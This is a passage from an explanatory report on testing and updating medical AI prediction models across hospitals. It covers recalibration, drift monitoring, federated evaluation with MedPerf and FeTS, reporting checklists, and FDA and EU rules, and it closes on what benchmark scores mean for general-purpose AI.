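Adjusting the intercept means estimating *a* and leaving *b* at 1. Recalibrating means estimating both. The data needs in the table are rough.

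| Repair | What it corrects | Local cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the intercept | Risks too high or too low on average | Tens |
| Recalibrate | Risks that are also too extreme or not extreme enough | 100 to 200 |
| Refit the coefficients | Inputs that matter more or less than before | At least 10 per coefficient |
| Retrain | Missing inputs or the wrong type of model | Often many hundreds |

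EuroSCORE's error at the end of the study can be corrected by adjusting *a*. Setting *a* to −1.05 multiplies every patient's odds by (0.028/0.972) ÷ (0.076/0.924), or 0.35, which brings the average prediction close to the observed death rate. A predicted risk of 20% becomes 8%. The COVID-19 model's predictions were also too extreme, with a pooled calibration slope of 0.50. Setting *b* to 0.5 would change a prediction of 90% to 75% and one of 10% to 25%, before any adjustment of *a*.

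A hospital that performs 500 heart operations a year might have 14 deaths among them. With one year of data, it could estimate the correction factor as between about 0.2 and 0.6, which is imprecise but clearly better than no correction. The slope *b* would be uncertain by about 0.5 either way, so it is too early to recalibrate. Refitting a model with 20 coefficients would require 200 deaths, or 14 years of operations, and by then the oldest records would be badly out of date.

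The first two repairs don't change how the model ranks patients, so they can't raise AUROC. They would not help a hip-fracture network that relies on the scanner. A hospital often can't make the deeper repairs itself. Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024), some of whom work for a device maker, point out in *Beyond One-Time Validation* that a hospital can stop using a commercial product but only the manufacturer has the technical access to retune it.

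### Watching for drift

EuroSCORE's ratio of predicted to observed deaths rose from 1.4 to 2.7, and a hospital monitoring only its AUROC would have missed the change. Calibration is therefore more useful to track than AUROC. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) proposes tracking the stability of calibration along with two measures from finance: a bound on how large losses could get, and cumulative regret, the total loss compared with the best available decisions. Systems that stay stable would need less frequent reviews.

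Hellmeier and colleagues suggest three triggers for a new check: a fixed schedule with frequent checks at first, events such as new equipment or a safety incident, and continuous monitoring of inputs and outputs.

How small a change a check can detect depends on the number of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the outcome has become more or less common than predicted by a fraction *d*, at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital needs roughly

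$$E\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}=\frac{7.8}{d^2}$$

predicted cases. That is about 200 for a 20% change and 31 for a 50% change. The hospital with 14 heart-surgery deaths a year would need 14 years to notice the first and over two years to notice the second. It would catch an error as large as EuroSCORE's within a year, since the model would predict 38 deaths and 14 patients would die. Checking more often doesn't add cases, and it does add false alarms, just as testing more subgroups does.

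Delayed outcomes make this slower. Deaths within 30 days are known after a month, but a model of ten-year survival can be wrong for a decade before anyone can measure its errors directly. Inputs and alarm counts are available immediately. Hellmeier and colleagues recount that during the COVID-19 pandemic, alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model rose substantially across 24 hospitals, and at least one large academic hospital switched the model off. Like a change in the inputs, a jump in alarms is a reason to label a random sample of recent cases.

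Successful treatment also makes a model look worse than it is, as in the example of the 1,000 monitored patients. *Maneras de mejorar los modelos de IA para la predicción de enfermedades* (*Medicina*, Buenos Aires, 2025) summarises a proposal to estimate what would have happened without the intervention before deciding to update or retire a model. Such estimates rest on assumptions that can't be fully tested against the monitoring data.

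### AEGIS, a set of rules for accepting updates

After each repair, someone has to decide whether the new model may replace the old one. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for this decision at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm. Their paper, *AEGIS*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 October 2026, according to Newsbeast.

In each round, developers retrain the model on all the data so far and test it on a fixed set of patients that they never use for training. For their sepsis example, Afdideh and colleagues apply these rules in order:

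1. Reject the new model if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. Send it to clinicians for review if its sensitivity is below 0.66, its specificity is below 0.60, or its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version.
3. Approve it with extra monitoring if 30% to 70% of the inputs in the newest batch of data have shifted, or if there are concerns about fairness or explainability.
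4. Otherwise approve it.

A separate alarm goes off if the model already in use does badly on the newest batch or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. A new model can therefore be approved while the alarm is on for the old one.

The team ran eleven rounds on public intensive-care records and used distorted data in some later rounds to trigger each decision. The table shows the first round and the last five.

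| Round | Newest data | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original hospital | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0.922 | Approve |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.922 | Approve with monitoring |
| 7 | Original hospital | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0.922 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with distorted values | 0.697 | 0.956 | 0.920 | Approve, alarm |
| 9 | Original hospital | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.919 | Approve |
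| 10 | 25,000 records, many with false labels | 0.428 | 0.999 | 0.912 | Reject, alarm |

Round 8 breaks the team's own rules because its sensitivity is 0.026 below the first version's, a larger drop than the one that led to a review of round 7. The thresholds also leave a gap between their ranges, so a batch in which 80% of the inputs have shifted triggers neither extra monitoring nor the alarm for shifted inputs.

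AUROC hardly changed in any round. The main change was to the alarm threshold, which the developers reset each time, trading sensitivity against specificity. The drop that led to the review of round 7 amounts to about eight patients with sepsis, if sepsis was as common in the fixed test set as in the training data. Resetting the threshold might have been enough, even in round 10.

A second example shows a drawback of a fixed test set. A model outlines brain tumours on scans and is scored from 0 to 1 on how much its outline overlaps with an expert's. The test set contains only scans taken after treatment, but from round 7 the developers added scans taken before surgery to the training data. The score on the test set fell from 0.742 to 0.698 by round 12, and every version after round 7 was rejected under the rules, although the training data had grown from 1,350 scans to 2,401. Meanwhile, the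 scores on new batches of pre-surgery scans rose from 0.89 to 0.93. A hospital that mostly scans patients before surgery might have been better off with one of the rejected versions.

Afdideh and colleagues describe their thresholds as illustrative and their work as a proof of concept, not a clinical evaluation. They recommend confidence intervals instead of fixed cut-offs when samples are small, as they usually are at a single hospital.

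### What a local check costs

There is little evidence on the resources that repeated validation requires. Afdideh and colleagues did not measure the computing resources or staff time their rules require. Hellmeier and colleagues consider repeated validation workable only if the true outcomes can be obtained with reasonable effort, ideally automatically.

The work of validating at each site probably depends more on the outcome than on the model. Hospitals already record deaths, so checking a mortality model takes little labelling. Checking a sepsis model takes much more if someone has to read each patient's notes to decide whether sepsis occurred. If that takes ten minutes per patient and 5% of patients have sepsis, finding 200 cases in a random sample means reading about 4,000 records. One check of one model would then take about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work for one person.

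Small hospitals can share this burden by pooling their checks, though a pooled check can hide a model's failure at one hospital. The five Dutch hospitals had about 350 deaths between them in eleven years, so together they would reach the minimum of 100 deaths roughly every three years.

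## How can many institutions test one model without sharing their data?

Hospitals that want to test a model together can rarely pool their patient records. Privacy laws restrict sharing, and Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) note in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* that hospitals often take several months or more to agree on a data-sharing contract. In federated evaluation, a coordinator instead sends the model to each hospital, which tests it on its own records and returns only the results.

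MedPerf is an open platform for such tests. One round works like this:

1. A committee, which may include clinicians, researchers, regulators and patient groups, defines the task. It decides which patients to include, how to label them and which measures to compute.
2. The committee supplies three containers, which are software packages that run in the same way on different computers. The first prepares data, the second holds an example model, and the third computes the scores.
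3. Each hospital labels its cases and runs the data container on them. This converts the records to the format the models expect, checks them for damage and computes summary statistics. The hospital then registers its dataset with a central server, which receives no patient records.
4. Model owners package their models in containers too. The committee approves the ones that pass a compatibility test.
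5. The hospital downloads each model, runs it on the prepared records, and uses the scoring container to compare the predictions with the labels.
6. Hospital staff review the results file and decide whether to upload it. The committee then analyses the results from all the sites, including how much they differ.

Federated training builds a model over a similar network. Each hospital adjusts the model on its own patients' data and returns the changed weights, the numbers that determine the model's predictions. A server combines them into a new version and sends it out, and the cycle repeats many times. In an evaluation, the model stays fixed. Karargyris and colleagues consider evaluation much less risky for patients than training, because a results file generally contains orders of magnitude less information than a set of weight updates.

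Federated training can improve a model for the hospitals that take part. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026), a model that detects iron deficiency from routine blood counts did better at 24 of 25 centres than the models those centres had trained alone. But this result doesn't show how well the model would work at a 26th centre. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) argues that federated external validation may be more valuable than federated training, because it is cheaper and directly addresses failures at new sites.

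### Forty-one tumour models at 32 institutions

In 2022, the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents. The models outline the parts of a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. Their developers could train on the same 1,251 cases, and the test set had 2,625. Of the 32 institutions, 24 had contributed no training data. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*.

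The main measure was the Dice score, which compares the model's outline Ŷ with an expert's outline Y:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|Y\cap\hat Y|}{|Y|+|\hat Y|}$$

If the expert marks 100 points, the model marks 120 and they share 88, the score is twice the shared points divided by the total marked, which is 176/220, or 0.80. Two experts who outline the same tumour score about 0.83 against each other on average. The top-ranked model had a median score above 0.9 at most institutions.

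Despite these good averages, the models scored lower at several institutions and failed completely on some scans. The failures occurred both at institutions that had supplied training data and at new ones. The best models scored about the same within any one institution, but their scores varied much more between institutions. A hospital would therefore gain little by choosing the top model over the other leading ones, and would learn more by testing any of them on its own scans.

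To keep the largest sites from dominating the result, the FeTS organisers ranked the models within each institution and gave every institution equal weight.

The researchers could explain some of the failures by looking at scans they held centrally. The top model sometimes marked bright areas caused by another disease as swelling around the tumour, and it missed small spots of tumour separate from the main one. They couldn't examine the scans that stayed in the hospitals and had little information about those patients or scanners, so they often couldn't tell why a site's scores were low.

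Labels were another problem. After the challenge, sixteen institutions were able to share their test cases, 1,201 in all, and one organiser found major labelling errors in 125 of them (10.4%), including empty outlines, duplicate scans and bleeding marked as tumour. Removing these cases did not change the results significantly. Experts at the federation's hospitals had also made their outlines by correcting ones drawn by models trained on earlier challenge data, which may have favoured models of the same kind.

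Zenk and colleagues found a partial check for labeling errors that a hospital could run itself. They ranked the cases by how well a strong model's outline matched the label, and the fifth with the worst match contained 54% of the cases with major labeling errors. Someone still has to review those cases, because deleting them automatically would also remove the model's real failures.

Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor, but setting up the software at every site took several weeks of emails and video calls. Five institutions could run only some of the models because of technical problems.

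### Networks with a common record format

MedPerf relies on each committee to write its own data preparation, and *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) criticises MedPerf for lacking a complete way to translate between hospitals' data. Members of Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an international research collaboration, instead convert their records once, for many studies, to the OMOP common data model. This format has the same tables and medical codes everywhere, so a program written at one site can run at the others. According to *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions*, researchers at the University of California have used it to check results from one campus on records from six health centres.

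Testing a model at many institutions without sharing their data can make external validation much faster. Such validation often comes three years or more after a model is published. *Feasibility and evaluation of a large-scale external validation approach for patient-level prediction* (Reps, Williams and colleagues, 2020) tested five models that predict stroke in women newly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. Once the team had rewritten the models for a common data format, they tested them on nine datasets from three countries within 60 days. In the six datasets with enough data, the mean AUROCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.63.

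A common format can't supply information that nobody recorded. American insurance claims rarely include smoking or blood pressure, which some of the stroke models use. The team left out blood pressure and counted patients with no smoking record as never-smokers. The scores therefore measure how the models perform on incomplete records, and the models might do better with complete inputs. The team also recalibrated every model to each database before plotting its calibration, so the plots don't show how far off the original probabilities were.

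Running the same program everywhere can also select different patients at each site. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning*, a federated training study, kept only episodes of care with at least 30% of the data present, which excluded 86.7% of episodes in one intensive-care database and 9.7% in another.

### Two sites at 0.80, and 0.65 together

Suppose Hospitals A and B each test a model on 100 sick and 100 healthy patients. The model gives each patient one of two scores, and a different scanner at Hospital B raises every score by 0.4.

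| Score | A: sick | A: healthy | B: sick | B: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |

Among pairs of one sick and one healthy patient from the same hospital, the sick patient scores higher in 64% of pairs and the two tie in 32%, at either hospital. Ties count half, so each hospital's AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, and their average is also 0.80.

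The AUROC for all 400 patients includes pairs with one patient from each hospital:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\sum_i\sum_j\frac{P_i}{P}\,\frac{N_j}{N}\,A_{ij}$$

P_i is the number of sick patients at site *i*, N_j is the number of healthy patients at site *j*, and P and N are the totals. A_ij is the chance that a sick patient from site *i* scores higher than a healthy one from site *j*, with ties counting half. Every sick patient at B scores higher than every healthy patient at A, and every sick patient at A scores lower than every healthy patient at B. The pooled AUROC is therefore (0.80 + 0.80 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.65.

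The difference matters if both hospitals use the same alarm threshold. At 0.5, the model would flag nobody at A and everybody at B, although it ranks patients equally well at both. The pooled AUROC wouldn't reliably reveal this problem. If A had 20 sick and 180 healthy patients and B had 180 sick and 20 healthy, with scores distributed as before, the pooled AUROC would be 0.95. The model would achieve this partly by telling the hospitals apart, as Zech and colleagues' jointly trained pneumonia network did. A coordinator should therefore ask for each site's AUROC and also its calibration, because calibration would reveal the shifted scores.

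Neither hospital can compute the cross-site terms alone. Cormode and Markov (2022), in *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers*, solve this by having each participant report how many cases and non-cases fall into each range of scores, as in the table above. Adding up these counts gives the pooled AUROC almost exactly, and 100 ranges or fewer are enough.

Sometimes the choice of method has little effect on measured performance. In *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression*, the AUROC was 0.646 with pooled records, 0.646 with a full federated analysis and 0.647 with a simpler site-by-site approach.

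### Small counts can identify patients

If a hospital reports that its test set contained one woman under 30 and that she had the disease, anyone who knows she was a patient there learns her diagnosis. Graphs can also reveal patient data. A curve of sensitivity against false alarms rises by one step for each sick patient, and Cormode and Markov cite earlier work showing that someone can partly reconstruct the underlying data from a published curve.

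Many networks therefore withhold small counts, which removes information about rare groups. *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM* (Schalk et al., 2022) compared a distributed test with one on pooled data and found similar AUROCs of 0.688 and 0.692. Calibration was harder to measure because, for every range of predicted risk above 30%, at least one site was not allowed to share its figures. The distributed calibration curve was wrong in those ranges, but it correctly showed whether the model overestimated or underestimated risk.

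Another protection is secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the total over all sites. But it would hide which hospital had a bad result, and finding that hospital is a main reason to test at many sites. Sites can instead report separately if they add random noise to each count. At a common privacy setting, the noise typically changes a count by one or two, which is unimportant for a count of 300 but matters for a count of 3.

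### Trusting the hospital and the model owner

MedPerf's server records which models ran on which datasets, so a coordinator can trace each result. These records can't prove that a hospital included all the patients it should have. Staff might leave out difficult cases, deliberately or because a database query missed them. Registering the dataset before the models arrive makes it harder to choose patients after seeing the scores. In 2023, Karargyris and colleagues planned to support hardware attestations, in which a computer's processor certifies what program it ran, but these would not reveal missing patients.

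The model owner also takes a risk, because a hospital that receives the weights could copy them, and an attacker could use them to reconstruct some of the patient data the model was trained on. MedPerf's protections for models were still in development in 2023, and its developers planned standard contract terms that forbid reverse engineering. Owners can instead keep the model on their own servers and let hospitals send it cases, as many commercial language models do. This protects the weights, but patient data leave the hospital, so the service has to comply with privacy law.

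### Do the results change what hospitals do?

Each institution can run the same code on its own data and return only summaries. Reps, Kim and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Implementation of the COVID-19 Vulnerability Index Across an International Network* to test the C-19 index on 14 databases through OHDSI. The index's developers had offered it to the public early in the pandemic to identify people at risk of severe COVID-19, but had built it from American insurance records that included no COVID-19 patients.

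The index had an AUROC of 0.73 in its developers' own test. Among patients with COVID-19, it scored 0.56 in South Korea, 0.53 in the United States and 0.36 in Spain, where it ranked patients worse than chance. The Spanish database came from primary care and recorded too few earlier hospital stays, one of the model's inputs, for the counts to be published, so missing inputs may explain some of that result. The researchers advised against using the index for decisions, but they didn't know whether anyone was using it, so the study can't show whether their advice had any effect.

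FeTS also advised that current models may need adapting to each institution before wide use. To measure an effect on decisions, researchers would have to record what hospitals planned to do with a model before and after seeing its results.

### Open data and empty regions

Map-makers and ecologists need federated evaluation less often than hospitals do. Many satellite images are free, and the Global Biodiversity Information Facility publishes species records from museums, surveys and volunteers. A researcher can often download the reference data and test someone else's model without asking the data holders to run it.

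In remote sensing and ecology, the larger problem is places without data. Some global ecological maps, for example, are built mostly on European and North American records. Testing a model at more institutions doesn't help where nobody has measured field plots. Surveys also define their classes differently, as hospitals do. Land with 15% tree cover is forest if the threshold is 10% but not if it is 30%.

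Open reference data also can't be hidden from developers, whereas the FeTS organisers keep some test data private so they can reuse them.

Some field data are private as well. Data owners may blur the locations of threatened species to protect them from poachers, or the locations of forest plots on private land. Moving a plot by a kilometre can match it to the wrong satellite pixel and make a good map look inaccurate. The owners could instead test the map at the exact locations and return only a summary of the errors, as hospitals do with patient data.

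## What do reporting guidelines and regulators require?

Journals and regulators influence how many hospitals a developer tests a model at, but neither sets a minimum. Journals use reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper should disclose, and regulators decide whether a company may sell the model as a medical device.

### Checklists from development to trial

TRIPOD+AI is the checklist for studies that build a prediction model or test one. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, present its 27 items, which replace a 2015 version written mainly for regression models. Several items help a reader judge whether a score will carry over to another site. Authors should report:

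- how many centres supplied data, and where they are
- how they divided the data between development and testing
- how the test data differ from the development data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors
- which performance measures they used, such as discrimination and calibration
- results with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups
- whether they examined how performance varied between hospitals or countries, and what they found.

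TRIPOD+AI covers what authors disclose. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model and isn't a tool for appraising quality. A team that split one hospital's records at random can satisfy every item by reporting that it did so, and the results item on variation between hospitals applies only to teams that examined it. Disclosure still helps, because authors should also give the number of cases for each data source, which would alert readers to the kind of imbalance between hospitals that inflated the score in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study.

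Reviewers can judge quality with *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which has 34 questions, 16 about how developers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. The questions about testing cover whether the patients were representative, whether test data leaked into training, whether each input would be available when the model runs, and whether the team measured calibration as well as discrimination. Another is whether people determined the outcome without using the model's inputs. For the original Epic Sepsis Model the answer would be no, because antibiotics counted both as an input and as a sign that sepsis had started.

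Under PROBAST+AI, the lack of external validation may count against a study at first, but reviewers may still rate its risk of bias as low if the developers used a large dataset and validated the model internally. A low rating then means only that the reported performance is a fair estimate for patients like those in the dataset. Reviewers separately rate whether those patients match the intended use, which Moons and colleagues call applicability. A hospital has to judge for itself whether they match its own patients.

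DECIDE-AI covers the small studies that follow a silent trial, in which staff see the model's output for the first time. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* lists the guideline's 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. For larger trials, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol and CONSORT-AI covers the final report. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a SPIRIT-AI protocol describes the planned system, the workflow and the handling of inputs and outputs. A CONSORT-AI report covers how people interacted with the system, what skills they needed and which errors occurred.

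These three guidelines also govern reporting, not quality. They include little on data splits or calibration because the model is already finished at the stage they cover. Under DECIDE-AI, authors instead describe the patients used for training and the results of earlier tests, or cite a paper that does. The items on inputs may matter most for a model moving to a new site. A protocol that specifies how images reach the model is a good place to record the file format, which caused the kidney network in Toronto to fail.

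### Do authors follow the checklists?

Adherence to TRIPOD+AI is generally poor. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* scored 53 studies of models that predict how COVID-19 patients will fare. Studies that used machine learning met 28% of TRIPOD+AI on average, and studies that used conventional statistics met 38% of the older TRIPOD. The gap may partly reflect a stricter standard in TRIPOD+AI, which many of the studies also predate.

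Studies most often leave out the information a second hospital would need. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* reviewed 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care. An AUROC was available for 64, but only 38 reported calibration and only 3 reported a prospective evaluation. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* found a better average adherence of 60% among 28 studies of cancer patients, but only 5 described how they handled variation in performance.

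Reporting in the abstracts of orthopaedic papers has changed little since the TRIPOD+AI checklist was published. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* compared 214 abstracts from before its publication with 308 from the following 18 months. The share that gave both the number of patients and the number of outcomes rose from 33% to 40%, which could be due to chance. None of the 522 abstracts met all four criteria checked. The full papers may report more, since abstracts are short.

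Few guidelines require rigorous validation. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (2026) reviewed 46 frameworks for evaluating medical AI. Of these, 11.4% called for validation on independent external data with a study design that suits the intended use, and 15.9% covered measures such as calibration or predictive values. Part of this shortfall is deliberate, because many of the frameworks are reporting checklists that leave the choice of method to researchers.

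### How an AI device reaches the American market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes to market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. New kinds of lower-risk devices can take the De Novo route, where the company must also show that the device is safe and effective. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, where the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The product must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Companies usually submit test results, but they don't have to run a prospective trial.

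Comparing each device with an earlier one, its predicate, can let performance decline over successive generations. Suppose a product may detect up to 2 percentage points fewer cases than its predicate and still count as equivalent. After five generations, a product could detect 10 points fewer than the original even if every company followed the rules. Lunde's team adds that many predicates never had rigorous clinical validation.

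Software also changes after clearance. Since 2022, American law has let a company agree on future updates with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how each will be made and tested, and the benefits and risks. A company that follows it doesn't need a new clearance for every update. The plan can cover changes that differ between hospitals, so a manufacturer could get advance permission to recalibrate its model at each site. Such a plan would contain tests like the acceptance rules that Afdideh and colleagues wrote in Stockholm.

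In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices from design to monitoring after sale, including advice on reporting performance in subgroups. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, only makes recommendations, so a company may use another method that meets the legal requirements. Lunde's team notes that the agency recommends prospective trials but doesn't require them, even for high-risk technologies.

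In 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper on devices that use generative models, which produce text or images instead of a single score. The paper creates no duties for manufacturers, but it presents a framework for assessing risk and possible approaches to testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that the agency invited comments until 19 October 2026.

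The FDA has also begun paying for independent monitoring. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests medical devices, announced an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in American hospitals. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data, build a public monitoring tool and test selected devices in its laboratory. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so if it collects the data after that, a full year of results can't be ready before spring 2028. The announcement doesn't explain how hospitals will establish the correct diagnosis for each case, which ECRI would need to measure sensitivity rather than just count alarms. Hospitals that volunteer may also have better data than the rest.

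### What evidence the authorised devices have

Lunde's team counted 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of these (2.5%) to a registered trial. Of the 34, twelve had posted results, twelve had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had evaluated outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission. Most of the authorised devices are in radiology, but only three of the 34 linked to a trial are.

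| Specialty | Share with a registered trial | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 10% | 6 of 62 |
| Heart and blood vessels | 10% | 12 of 126 |
| Radiology | 0.3% | 3 of 1,059 |
| Anaesthesiology | 0% | 0 of 22 |
| All others | 15% | 13 of 88 |

Most of the 34 trials provide little evidence about performance at new sites. Only 9 enrolled more than 500 people, 23 took place only in the United States, and only 9 reported any results by subgroup. In 28, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patient outcomes, and companies sponsored 32.

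The count almost certainly misses some evidence. The team found trials mainly through registration numbers in the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Those summaries would omit any trial that began later, although a separate search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, could have found it. The count also leaves out tests that companies ran but never published. The team had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the figures are not enough to conclude that AI devices have less evidence than others. The team also describes the 34 trials as prospective but lists 4 of them as retrospective.

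An earlier count found more validation. Eurasia Review's *Almost Half Of FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices* describes a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study of 521 authorisations by Chouffani El Fassi, Henderson and colleagues. The researchers found no published clinical validation for 226 devices (43%), retrospective validation for 144, and prospective validation for 148, apparently including 22 randomised trials. The article's headline refers to training on patient data, but the researchers counted validation.

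That puts prospective validation at 28% of devices in 2024, against 2.5% with a registered trial in the newer study. The figures probably differ because a device tested on new patients in an unregistered study counts in the first but not the second. The 2.5% measures public registration more than testing. Registration still matters, because a company can otherwise leave a disappointing result unpublished without anyone knowing.

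### Duties in the European Union

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually falls into a class that needs review by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. The manufacturer has to support its claims with a clinical evaluation that covers normal conditions of use. It may rely on data from an equivalent device only if it has sufficient access to those data, a stricter condition than under the 510(k) route. After sale, it has to keep collecting data on safety and performance.

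The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body's review. Three of them concern the problems of moving a model between sites:

- The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the system will run, as far as its purpose requires.
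- The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the instructions for use must state its accuracy and how the company measured it.
- The company must monitor the system's performance throughout its lifetime.

The AI Act comes closer than American practice to requiring testing under local conditions. A system trained and tested on data reflecting its intended setting is legally presumed to meet the Act's requirement that data suit that setting. But the Act doesn't define "sufficiently representative" or specify a number of sites, so much will depend on technical standards and how notified bodies interpret them.

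These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. For other high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, the new date is 2 December 2027.

### Should companies need evidence from several sites before clearance?

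The case for a requirement is that performance varies a lot between hospitals and a single hospital can do little about it. The Dutch heart centres each had four to seven deaths a year, too few to notice a bad model quickly, whereas a company can combine data from many hospitals before it sells anything. The lack of evidence also affects other countries, because developers often use FDA clearance to sell a device abroad, including in countries that can't assess it themselves. Lunde's team also cites a study of 950 AI devices in which 6% had recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance, though this doesn't show that more testing would have prevented the recalls.

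The main objections to requiring prospective trials at several hospitals are cost and delay. Investigators have to connect the software to different record systems, train the staff and agree on definitions of the outcome. By the time the trial ends, the company may have replaced the version under test. Young companies also often depend on investors who reward clearance more than proof of benefit. The FDA holds evidence that outsiders can't see, so a lack of published studies doesn't prove that its review was poor. Even after a trial, each new hospital would still need to check the software locally.

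These objections apply much more strongly to prospective trials than to tests on past data. Federated evaluation can cover many institutions within months, as it did for Reps and colleagues' stroke models. A company could have one frozen version of its product tested this way before clearance and publish the results for each site. That would not show how staff use the output or whether patients benefit, but it would catch many models that fail on another hospital's scanners or patients.

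Lunde's team proposes a similar order, in three stages. Before clearance, companies would test their models on past data from diverse patients and report results by demographic group. Around the time of clearance, they would run a prospective study with at least 500 patients at one or more sites. After clearance, they would run a trial with at least 2,000 patients at several centres and measure patient outcomes.

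The order makes sense, but the patient numbers are hard to defend. The team justifies 500 by noting that most existing trials are smaller, which is not a statistical reason. At a disease rate of 10%, 2,000 patients spread evenly over ten hospitals would include only 20 sick patients per hospital, too few to measure sensitivity precisely at any one site. Small subgroups have the same problem.

Two thousand patients are also too few to detect most effects on survival. A trial needs about 5,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 4% to 3%. The proposal sets no minimum number of sites, although that number is the main factor in how well a company can predict performance at a new site.

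### Standards for maps and species models

Forest maps and species forecasts do not need regulatory approval before publication. Standards in these fields come from journals, scientific networks and programmes that pay for carbon savings.

Species modellers have a checklist called ODMAP (Overview, Data, Model, Assessment and Prediction), published in *Ecography* in 2020. Authors use it to report how they divided the data, assessed the model and handled predictions for conditions outside the data. Like TRIPOD+AI, it sets out what authors should report. Araújo and colleagues' *Standards for distribution models in biodiversity assessments* (2019) is closer to PROBAST+AI because it is used to grade each part of a study as gold, silver, bronze or deficient.

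For satellite maps, the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, which coordinates space agencies' work, has four validation stages. A product reaches the first once researchers have checked it at a small number of places, typically fewer than 30. The third requires statistically rigorous error estimates across places and periods that represent conditions worldwide. The fourth resembles recurring validation, but researchers repeat the estimates for each new version of the product rather than at each user's site. For maps of land-cover change, *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change* (Olofsson and colleagues, 2014) recommends a random sample of check points and area estimates with confidence intervals.

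Countries that report emissions to the United Nations follow guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which call for estimates that are neither too high nor too low as far as anyone can judge, with their uncertainty stated. Some programmes that pay for preserving forests also tie payment to that uncertainty. The World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility, for example, holds back a larger share of a country's claimed emissions savings when the estimate is less certain, so a country can earn more by checking more field plots. Medical device companies in the United States have no such incentive. Lunde's team finds that reimbursement there covers cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that they benefit patients, and wants insurers to tie payment to that benefit.

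## What do these failures imply for testing general-purpose AI before release?

A medical device has an intended use, so a regulator can ask whether the test patients resemble the people it will serve. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, have no single intended use. The same model may summarise a patient's notes, repair a bank's software and explain a tenancy law. Its developer can't set aside data from a typical hospital for testing or check randomly chosen points on a map, because nobody has a list of where people will use the model and for what tasks.

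Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, ask what a benchmark score (the result on a fixed set of test tasks) can mean for general-purpose AI. One can define a probability distribution over all possible conversations, but future conversations need not follow it. What a user types next depends on the user's aims, the interface, the task and the model's last answer. A benchmark average estimates performance for the process that produced the benchmark, and it guarantees nothing about real use without a reason to think that real use follows the same process.

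The model's own influence on the conversation is a complication that most hospital models don't have. Earlier, Q stood for the distribution of cases at a new site, whichever model the site used. In a conversation it depends on the model f:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q_f}\,L(f,Z)$$

Here Z is a whole conversation and L measures how badly the model behaved in it. A model that asks a clarifying question gets a different reply from the user than one that guesses, so recorded conversations with one model are an imperfect test of another.

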